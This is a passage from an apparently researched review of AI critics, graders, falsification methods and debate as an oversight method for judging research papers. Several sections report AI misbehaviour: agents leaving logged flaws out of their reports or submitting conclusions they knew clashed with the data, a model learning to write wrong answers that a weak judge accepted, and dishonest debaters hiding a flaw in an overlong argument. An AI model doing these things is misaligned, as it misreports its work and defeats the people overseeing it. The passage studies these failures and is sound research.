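ProReviewer's log may explain some of this lead. ReviewRL uses the same base model, training stages and rewards but has no log, and it reported 12% of the faulty findings, half of ProReviewer's share. Extra computation may also contribute, as in the memory paper, because ProReviewer makes about 20 calls to its model and uses about 135,000 tokens per paper. But TreeReview used about 550,000 tokens and reported only 10% of the faulty findings, so computation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fang and colleagues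 removed the log in a separate experiment, but they measured only the quality of the reviews, not how many planted errors the agent found.

Some of the detections are probably wrong. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, judged whether each review had identified the error, and its precision was 88% in a check of 50 decisions. It sometimes gave credit for a general remark on a related topic, such as a request to discuss generalisability. The researchers didn't run ProReviewer on the unedited papers, so we don't know how often it makes the same objections to sound reasoning.

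### Faults that the critic found but did not report

To learn why ProReviewer missed errors, Fang and colleagues read the logs and reviews for 150 undetected cases, 50 for each kind of error. In about half of the altered results, the agent had not compared the changed value with the relevant table or figure. Of the 50 undetected edits to findings, 12 reversed cause and effect. Only three of those 12 reviews mentioned the claim, all vaguely. "A causes B" and "B causes A" can both sound plausible, so a critic has to work out from the experiment's design which one the evidence supports.

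ProReviewer missed faulty conclusions for a different reason. In 44% of the undetected cases, it had recorded the problem in its log but left it out of the review. In one case, it had marked a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, yet its review criticized only missing baselines and limited ablations. If the sample is typical, the log contained about 59% of the faulty conclusions (the 27% that ProReviewer reported, plus 44% of the remaining 73%).

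This is a good argument for sending objections to conclusions directly to the grader, before anyone condenses them into a balanced review. Sending the entire log would be riskier, since it also contains doubts that the agent had good reason to drop. A critic could instead return its most serious objection to each main conclusion and list the rest separately.

The critic can also misinterpret evidence. Two experts checked 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews of 30 real papers, along with the log entries behind them. The entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries matched the paper. Many errors came from reading the wrong row or column of a table. In others, ProReviewer added an explanation that the paper had not given. For example, one paper reported that its method of shrinking a model reduced computation by only 38% at a high compression ratio. In its log, ProReviewer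 attributed this to the model's attention layers, although the cited passage did not establish that cause. A grader therefore needs to check a critique against the paper, not just the critic's notes.

### Missing information in psychology papers

The memory paper's main fault is a missing experiment, and critics seem to have particular trouble noticing what is absent. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 10 errors in each of 10 psychology papers. He drew them from a list of 62 kinds of error, covering statistics, causal inference, generalisability and whether a measure captures what it is meant to. The first set was too easy for the models, so he made it harder by deleting passages as well as altering them. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated the main outcome.

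The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the errors. A commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught the fewest, at 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Different models therefore miss different errors, which is some reason to use a critic other than the model that wrote the paper. Litvak also cites a study in which Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and the best configuration found 71.6% of them.

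All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak deleted a paper's disclosures about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and its statement that it reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers reported only the analyses that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about them. Litvak connects this with AbsenceBench, a test in which models compare a document with a shortened copy and identify what is missing. Models do badly on it even though they can see both versions.

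A critic should notice the missing run in the memory paper more easily than a deleted disclosure. A deleted disclosure leaves no trace, but the memory paper still states its causal claim, so a critic can ask what evidence that claim would need. This is a reason to have a critic name the missing evidence for each conclusion, though Litvak did not test such an instruction.

The score of 71 covers errors of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often faulty conclusions were detected. The clearest sign that performance varies by type of error comes from Refine.ink, the other commercial tool, which was among the best systems at finding errors in methods, statistics and internal consistency but among the weakest on causal inference and generalisability. Litvak also only spot-checked the planted errors and the automatic scoring, so small differences between systems mean little.

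The number of comments would be a problem for a grader. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments on the 10 papers, or about 51 per paper, and about seven of those 51 matched a planted error. Many of the others may be correct, since the original papers had weaknesses of their own. Pooling comments from all 11 systems in the results would make the problem worse, giving the grader 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, before removing duplicates.

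### Technical and interpretive errors

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They made three faulty copies of each paper, and nearly every copy had one error in each of four categories: numbers, mathematics, citations and general issues. The errors were subtle, clear or blatant. Twelve systems then reviewed the copies, and a panel of three models judged whether each review had identified each error. On one paper, a researcher judged 132 of the same cases without seeing the panel's decisions and agreed with the panel on 127.

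The two systems with the highest overall scores were Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with a long set of reviewing instructions. The table gives their detection rates for each category, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

| Category | Planted error closest to a fault of interpretation | GPT-5.5 | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | None | 79.5%, 91.1% | 80.0%, 91.1% |
| Mathematics | None | 75.6%, 91.1% | 73.8%, 77.8% |
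| Citations | A cited result loses one of its conditions | 18.2%, 57.8% | 46.7%, 53.3% |
| General issues | A conclusion extends to cases that nobody studied | 72.7%, 84.4% | 82.2%, 84.4% |

The high rates for general issues include detections of typos and inconsistent notation, which critics noticed more often than claims with no evidence behind them. Across the ten stronger systems, the average detection rate in astrophysics was 53.5% for these subtle errors, 41.0% for clear errors, such as a reference to evidence that the paper never presents, and 69.3% for blatant ones. The corresponding rates in machine learning were 71.1%, 45.2% and 80.7%.

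Unsupported generalisations were one of three kinds of blatant general error, but Zubeldia and colleagues do not give a separate rate for them. With only 15 blatant general errors per field across all three kinds, such a rate would rest on a handful of cases. In one paper about a particular kind of black-hole system, the edit added that turbulence would dominate "across all classes of compact binary inspirals", which is explicitly broad. An overclaim such as "The module improves planning" is less obvious, and a critic can catch it only by asking what the benchmark measures. Zubeldia and colleagues also say that their test does not cover missing controls, the adequacy of experiments or interpretive judgement.

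Some of the citation errors are real faults of interpretation, of a kind that can also lead to smoothing. For example, one source had found competitive limits on dark matter "for several leptonic channels", and the edit removed that condition. Only Skepthical always retrieved the cited papers, and in astrophysics it found 46.7% of the citation errors, compared with at most 26.7% for any other system. Claude Code, a general coding agent, could also have retrieved them but never did in astrophysics, according to its logs. In machine learning, several models without the sources did about as well as Skepthical, probably because the literature was already in their training data. A critic can judge how a paper interprets earlier work only if it already has knowledge of that work or is required to read it.

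### How often critics raise false alarms

A false alarm is a criticism of something that is sound. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by having every system review the papers without planted errors, and they report the share of each system's flags that are clearly false. In astrophysics, this share was below 9% for all main systems except two small open models. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the other nine systems, and the highest of the nine reached 22.7%. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

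These figures probably understate how often critics object unfairly to conclusions. Before the count, a model discarded criticisms in each review that were tentative or open to interpretation. The judges could also label a flag ambiguous, which did not count as false. They agreed much less about general criticisms than about planted errors (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90), and no person checked their verdicts on false alarms. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence that critics rarely make unfair objections to an interpretation.

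Even accurate flags do not separate sound papers from faulty ones. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unedited astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three were clearly false. A grader that deducted marks for every flag would penalise all of these papers, mostly for minor problems. To lower the score for the right reason, the grader has to check whether the flagged problem undermines the main conclusion.

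*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) presents the AI Correctness Checker, which uses one copy of GPT-5 to look for mistakes in a published paper and another to check each candidate and remove false alarms. The second copy also marks mistakes that could change a result or its interpretation. In 60 papers with at least one mistake marked this way, human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes, a precision of 83.2%.

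Bianchi and colleagues measured recall separately by planting 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60.0% of them, averaged over three runs. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and less well on text (55.9%) and cross-references (53.8%). The researchers did not report results without the filtering step, so it is unclear how much that step contributed to the precision.

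Their results on seriousness are more relevant to grading. The checker marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive and the experts marked 86, with 62 in common. A model can therefore pick out serious mistakes fairly well when each mistake has a definite right answer. But the checker's instructions exclude experimental design choices, so it would probably not flag the missing run in the memory paper.

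Critics sometimes criticise material they have never seen. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave two older open models the text of papers without the figures and told them to write "not assessable" where a figure was missing. Half of the text-only reviews described figures anyway. This is a good reason to require an exact quotation or a location for every objection, so that a simple program can check the quotation or location before the grader sees the objection.

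### Does aiming the critic help?

The closest tests of a critic focused on conclusions compare different prompts given to the same model. Zubeldia and colleagues used three. The free-form prompt was only a request for a referee report. The 471-word concise prompt had instructions to check citations, numbers, mathematics and logical consistency. The 5,946-word detailed prompt included a check for sweeping generalisations and for evidence that a paper mentions but never presents.

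The table averages the published rates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Code, which also runs on Claude Opus 4.7.

| Measure | Free-form | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: numbers found | 47.8% | 73.4% | 76.9% |
| Astrophysics: mathematics found | 31.9% | 63.7% | 61.8% |
| Astrophysics: citation errors found | 11.2% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Astrophysics: general issues found | 46.7% | 39.4% | 55.5% |
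| Astrophysics: share of flags that are false | 6.0% | 20.1% | 4.4% |
| Machine learning: numbers found | 45.6% | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Machine learning: mathematics found | 38.3% | 82.7% | 75.6% |
| Machine learning: citation errors found | 14.5% | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| Machine learning: general issues found | 55.0% | 58.7% | 71.7% |
| Machine learning: share of flags that are false | 6.5% | 16.4% | 13.5% |

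The concise prompt greatly improved detection of numerical and mathematical errors. In astrophysics, however, it lowered detection of general issues in three of the four set-ups, even though it covered logical consistency. It also more than tripled the average share of false flags in that field, mostly through mistaken objections to the mathematics. A checklist that lists both technical and interpretive faults can therefore direct even more attention to the technical ones.

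The detailed prompt found more general issues than the free-form prompt in all four set-ups and both fields. The gains were 6 to 11 percentage points in astrophysics, none of them individually significant, and 2 to 29 points in machine learning, where three of the four were significant. This is some evidence that specific instructions about claims and evidence help. But the detailed prompt also differed in many other ways, and general issues include typos as well as overclaims, so the gain may not have come from the check for generalisations.

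Alharbi tested a much shorter instruction on 145 errors planted in 55 conference submissions. Some were errors of interpretation, such as a reversed conclusion or "performs comparably" changed to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". The models found 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2% when also told to verify the paper's claims. That instruction focused on matching numbers, tables and figures with the text, and the paper reports its effect only for all errors together, so the result doesn't show whether it helps models find faulty conclusions. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the statements that reversed the direction of an effect, though one found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims. Stronger models might also gain less from the instruction, since GPT-5.5 already found 60.5% of Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics errors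 with the free-form prompt.

A critic asked to check only a paper's conclusions probably finds more faults in them than a general review does, but these five studies do not establish this. None of them compares the two approaches using the same model and the same faulty conclusions. None tests whether a critic does better with the whole paper or with only the claims and experiments. We also learn little from the false-alarm figures about objections to interpretation, because the researchers either excluded such objections or did not check them.

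A direct test would use pairs of papers like the two versions of the memory paper, one with the crucial control and one without. Each critic would have the same token budget and would score only if it raised the right objection to the faulty version and withdrew it for the sound one. Running the critics would be cheap, since Litvak paid about $0.30 per paper for GPT-5.5. Most of the cost would be expert time to confirm that the control rules out the rival explanation.

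## Does testing alternative explanations expose weak conclusions?

A critic can object that extra computation might explain the memory module's gain, but this is only a possibility until someone tests it. The logic of such a test is simple, but people and AI agents often apply it badly. The hardest parts seem to be thinking of the right alternative explanation and deriving its predictions.

### From a rival explanation to a test

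The procedure has four steps.

1. List the explanations that would also produce the observed results.
2. Find a test for which those explanations predict different outcomes.
3. Run the test, or ask the author to run it.
4. Narrow the claim to what the evidence now supports.

The memory paper lacks a control in which the plain agent gets the same amount of computation. In that control, the plain agent should also score about 64 if extra computation caused the rise, but stay near 61 if planning did.

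This approach owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their claims rather than collect support for them. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), trained scientists ask what they would expect to see if their hypothesis were wrong, even when they welcome a result. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains a more precise version, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, in which a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. A second run with the module is not a severe test of the planning claim, because the claim would pass even if it were false.

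Singha Roy and colleagues' skeptic agent searches existing documents for contrary evidence, but testing rival explanations may require a result that nobody has produced yet.

### How far a result should shift the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let $C$ be the explanation that extra computation caused the rise, $M$ the explanation that better planning caused it, and $E$ a new piece of evidence. In its odds form, the rule is

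$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid M)}$$

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is under each explanation.

The 3-point gain is equally likely under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the plain agent is then run with matched computation and scores 63.8. A score this close to 64 might have a probability of 0.8 if computation is the cause and 0.1 if planning is. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so even odds become 8 to 1 for computation. A grader who started at 4 to 1 for planning would end up at 2 to 1 for computation.

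The probabilities are invented, and in practice they would depend on how much the benchmark score varies between runs. If it often moved by 3 points by chance, a score of 63.8 would be nearly equally likely under either explanation, and the odds would hardly change. Both explanations can also be partly true. A control score of 62.5 would suggest that computation accounts for about half of the gain.

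Bayes' rule compares only the explanations on the list. A control score of 61.0 would have been strong evidence against computation as the explanation, but it would not have shown whether the module helped the agent plan or recall facts, because both explanations predict that score. Telling them apart would require a different test.

### What happens when people try it

Psychologists have tested simple versions of this procedure on people. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted participants to consider the opposite of what they believed, either with direct instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than instructions to be fair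 and unbiased did. The strict prompt that Li, Wang and colleagues gave to AI reviewers was closer to an instruction to be fair, which may be one reason it did so little to counter rhetoric.

Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst draws a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst then gives more weight to the items that best distinguish between the hypotheses and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

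Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation either to use ACH, after half a day of training, or to work without it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. They also knew the base rates, or each tribe's share of the population.

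| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate, probably in part because it has no step for base rates. By Bayes' rule, the man had a 46% chance of being from the Conda tribe and an 8% chance of being from the Acanda. But 30% of the population were Conda and only 5% were Acanda, so the evidence fitted the two tribes about equally well. An analyst who ignored the base rates therefore had almost no reason to prefer Conda, the right answer, to Acanda, one of the least likely.

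Only five of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the method's rule of basing their conclusion on the evidence against each hypothesis. Most of the others also counted evidence in favour. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) also analysed this experiment in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* and found that the ACH group's probability estimates were less coherent than the other group's and marginally less accurate.

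Earlier tests were smaller and also had mixed results. Dhami and colleagues describe one by Lehner and colleagues in which ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) only among people with no experience of analysis. Whitesmith later found no reduction in confirmation bias. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that earlier evaluations used numerical evidence that participants could assume was accurate, which is rarely true of real intelligence. Participants in these tests could also only interpret the evidence they had, whereas researchers can often run a new experiment.

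### Agents that had the evidence and misread it

AI agents have a similar problem, and an experiment in simulated biology shows which step they find hardest. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built 60 artificial organisms, each with 20 genes, three external signals, three measurable traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could change genes or signals and observe the traits, then had to diagnose the fault and propose a way to restore the healthy traits.

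All seven models were better at the repair than at the diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A change to one gene can compensate for a fault in another, so a successful repair does not prove that the agent understood the cause. Likewise, the memory module's higher score does not prove that the cause of the improvement is understood.

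Because the researchers had designed the organisms, they could calculate what every possible experiment would show under every possible fault. The available experiments could identify the true fault in 53 of the 60 organisms. The agents were not much better than chance at choosing useful experiments. Of those they ran, 24.1% could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% for random choices. They still ran at least one such experiment before giving their diagnosis in 91% of the relevant sessions, but the diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions.

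To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same 43 records of experiments, with different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The record, the two rival causes and what each one predicts | 88% to 100% |
| The record and the two rival causes | 51% to 74% |
| The record only | 37% to 77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it correctly when they were given the predictions. Every model was less accurate when it had to derive the predictions itself. A grader usually has only the record, so the last row best matches its situation.

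This is a reason for graders to write down what each explanation predicts before looking at the results. But those predictions have to be correct. The researchers could calculate them because they knew how each organism worked, which nobody knows in a real study. Several of the models are well behind the current best, so newer ones may derive predictions more reliably.

The models also struggled to recognise inconclusive results. For 43 results, the two causes predicted almost the same reading, and the models gave the right answer only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually chose the cause whose prediction was numerically closer. This is like treating the 3-point gain as evidence for planning when computation predicts it equally well.

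Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 71% of sessions where they had both raised and lowered the faulty component's activity, compared with 4% where they had changed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the cause easier to see, but agents that already suspected the right component may also have tested it more thoroughly.

Sometimes an agent correctly identifies a problem with its conclusion but keeps it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent working out the structure of a molecule. Its proposed structure implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measurement showed three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway.

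In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent generated its own test data and concluded that a hypothesis was false because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on it. In its report, the agent considered whether the artificial data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and then dismissed it for irrelevant reasons. The same agent had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data. The report would probably have passed a rubric item that required only a discussion of alternative explanations.

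Agents can also test alternative explanations well. In one case from *EurekaBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra studied a simulated brain circuit. One change to the circuit could have weakened its response by altering the cells' voltage or how easily current flowed through them. The agent adjusted the inputs so that the voltage stayed almost exactly the same, and the response was still about 36 times weaker, so voltage could not be the whole explanation. The memory paper needs the same kind of control, though a single example doesn't show how often agents do this.

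### Explanations missing from the list

Even a perfect test can only distinguish between explanations that someone has thought of. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had to find an equation from measurements they chose themselves. The true curve had a narrow peak in a region with no initial measurements, and both agents measured that region less often than a random search would have. The agent that focused more on places where its candidate equations disagreed missed the peak in every trial, because it used its measurements to separate nearly identical curves that were all wrong.

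The same thing could happen with the memory paper. A researcher who listed only planning and recall as explanations could design a good test to separate them, find that the planning tasks improved more, and publish the wrong conclusion because they had not listed computation.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ULTRADISCOVERY*, tested whether it helps to make an agent keep a list of rival explanations. They built a simulated world and taught agents a theory about it that later turned out to be inadequate. To replace it, an agent had to realise that objects in different places could be the same hidden individual. Without intervention, the agents gave up the old theory's central assumption in 46.1% of episodes on average, but none of the 11 models in the main comparison proposed the hidden individuals.

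Five of these models then used a procedure based on falsification, which kept a list of rival explanations with their predicted outcomes and screened each new test by which explanations it could refute. The agents did experiment more, and episodes in which they never requested an intervention fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. But on average they made only 0.26 more of the world's 18 possible discoveries (95% interval −0.03 to 0.56). Asking the agents to review their own work periodically had about the same effect (0.23 more discoveries) with far fewer calls to the model.

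A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether the agents' notes stated each discovery, and software checked whether the agents had gathered the evidence for it. On 51 examples that three experts had labelled together, the model agreed closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.88 on whether the notes stated a discovery and 0.75 on whether they tied it to evidence. Poor judging is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the small gain. But the world was designed to require an unfamiliar concept, whereas extra computation is a familiar explanation that a competent critic could suggest. The procedure may help more when the correct alternative explanation is already well known.

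### Automated falsification

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses automatically and limits how often it accepts a false one. One agent takes a hypothesis, such as "gene A regulates substance B", and proposes a measurable consequence. Another model checks that the consequence is relevant. A second agent then writes code to test the consequence on existing datasets and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis of no relationship is true.

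POPPER combines the tests by converting each p-value $p_i$ into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and multiplying the results:

$$e_i = \kappa \, p_i^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad E = \prod_i e_i$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The system accepts the hypothesis once $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false positive rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 10. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 no more than 10% of the time, so the limit holds even if the system decides after each test whether to continue.

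The table follows one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The e-values come from the formula with $\kappa = 0.5$, which matches the published totals.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein physically interact with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
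| Does the gene's activity vary with that of the pathway's genes? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do inherited variants that change the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants of the gene affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no p-value, and the published total is what you get if you treat the missing value as 1. The final total is above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

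The researchers measured false positives by shuffling columns of the data to remove any real relationship. They used findings from published research and gene-editing experiments to measure how many true hypotheses the system accepted. The figures below are for DiscoveryBench, a collection covering six fields, followed by sets of hypotheses about two immune proteins, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma.

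| Version | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3%, 8.2%, 8.5% | 63.8%, 58.0%, 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4%, 34.0%, 30.0% | 61.0%, 89.7%, 71.7% |
| POPPER with a standard way of combining p-values | 31.1%, 26.4%, 17.3% | 74.1%, 80.0%, 65.0% |

POPPER stayed close to its 10% limit, though slightly above it on DiscoveryBench. The e-values were important, and so was the relevance check, because a test unrelated to the hypothesis can still give a significant result. Staying near the limit also depends on the model that designs and runs the tests. These figures are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2.

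Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians did the same task for interleukin-2. POPPER's error rates were not significantly different from theirs, and it was 9.7 times as fast, but a comparison with only nine experts could easily miss a real difference. Three of the researchers also rated 90 of the proposed tests. They judged 77% of them to follow strongly from the hypothesis, compared with 85% in the relevance checker's ratings.

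POPPER tries to reject the null hypothesis that there is no relationship at all, rather than refute the hypothesis in favour of a rival explanation. For the memory paper, the null hypothesis would be that the module has no effect on the score, and repeated runs would probably reject it. But extra computation would also raise the score. The error rates in the table are for data with no real relationship, so they don't measure how often POPPER would accept a hypothesis that attributes a real effect to the wrong cause. POPPER could test the cause only if its first agent proposed the matched control and had the data to run it.

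More recent systems also focus on statistical errors. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 425 expert-checked hypothesis-testing tasks and trained an agent on artificial tasks with known answers. The agent outperformed GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the benchmark. In one example, GPT-5.4 detected outliers in the data but still used a method sensitive to them, which led to a false discovery. The scoring covers both the p-value and the conclusion, so it could catch this kind of mistake. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies e-values to many findings at once to limit the share of reported findings that are false. A grader could use such methods to check whether an effect is real before asking what caused it.

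### Reanalysis and new experiments

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that reanalysing existing data is not enough. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find no relationship. Both had to make choices a researcher could defend, and each produced the result it was told to find.

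The first agent reported that the depression score was 0.045 points lower for every 10 additional units of vitamin D (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second reported a change of +0.0005 points per single unit (interval −0.0050 to +0.0060), which is +0.005 per 10 units (−0.050 to +0.060). The first estimate lies inside that last interval, so the results are less contradictory than they look. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect. But a reader who saw only one of the reports could still get the wrong impression, and neither report could show whether vitamin D was the cause.

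Fa and Culjak propose that every claim made with an agent's help should come with the best attempt to refute it. Serious attempts used to take a lot of work, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can also try to refute one. They acknowledge that POPPER shows this is feasible, but note that it has only analysed existing data, and they want agents to design new experiments as well.

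Testing alternative explanations would be easier in much AI research than in medicine. The matched control for the memory paper takes one more run of a benchmark, while finding out whether vitamin D reduces depression would take a trial on people. Graders could therefore require such a control when it is easy to run and ask for a narrower claim when it isn't.

### Debate

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. For the memory paper, one model could argue that planning caused the gain and the other that computation did. The second model could win only by developing the rival explanation, which a single author has little reason to do.

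In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for opposing answers to reading-comprehension questions in one or two turns, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues (2024) had better results with language models as debaters. Only the debaters could read the passage, so each side could quote evidence that the other left out. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

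Several of these studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse under consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. The author of a research paper also argues for one conclusion, but has normally chosen which conclusion to defend.

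*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to argue against its own assessment of the answer. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three of five pairs of models and had no significant effect for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. If the verdict is used as a reward, accepting a wrong answer is a more important error than rejecting a correct one.

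Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be as good as a full debate for tasks like these.

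### Debates about facts and about mathematics

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared human and AI judges. People's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy. With debate, language models with assigned personas judged correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar facts about science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the wider topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%. Consultancy had no significant effect.

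AI judges had mixed results. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this difference was not quite significant. Using several AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges abandoned a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. A panel of near-identical graders could therefore come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

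Debate can also supply the reward in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers instead gave a peak of 77.3%.

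This worked only when each critique was limited to 150 words. In early tests without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues note that the limit can also stop a critic from making a subtle point clearly.

None of these experiments tested debate on interpreting research. The mathematics judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning supported it, and the factual questions also had known answers. Elasky and colleagues describe using debate in areas without known answers, such as experimental design, as a hypothesis for future work.

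Debate's benefit for judges who can't see the passage probably carries over to graders who haven't read all of a paper's logs and sources. A debater could quote the line showing that the module made the model process more text. But the memory paper has no control result to quote, so the most debaters can do is persuade the judge that the control is missing and that the claim depends on it.

### Arguments too long to refute

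A flawed argument can have so many steps that an honest opponent cannot find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated-argument problem. In a common example, a dishonest debater claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. The debater divides the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor of the number. Only one of these claims needs to be false. An honest opponent can quickly show by other means that the number isn't prime, but no known fast method would find the range that contains the divisor.

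This is a problem for debates in which the opponent must choose one step to challenge and the judge looks only at that step. An opponent who guessed would find the false claim once in 1,000 attempts, so the dishonest debater would nearly always win, even without knowing where the mistake is.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules. One debater, the prover, still divides the argument into steps, but the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each step is true instead of choosing one to attack. The prover then has to challenge one of those probabilities, and the debate continues on that step. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without finding the mistake, and a prover who doesn't know which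 step is false can't tell which estimate is wrong.

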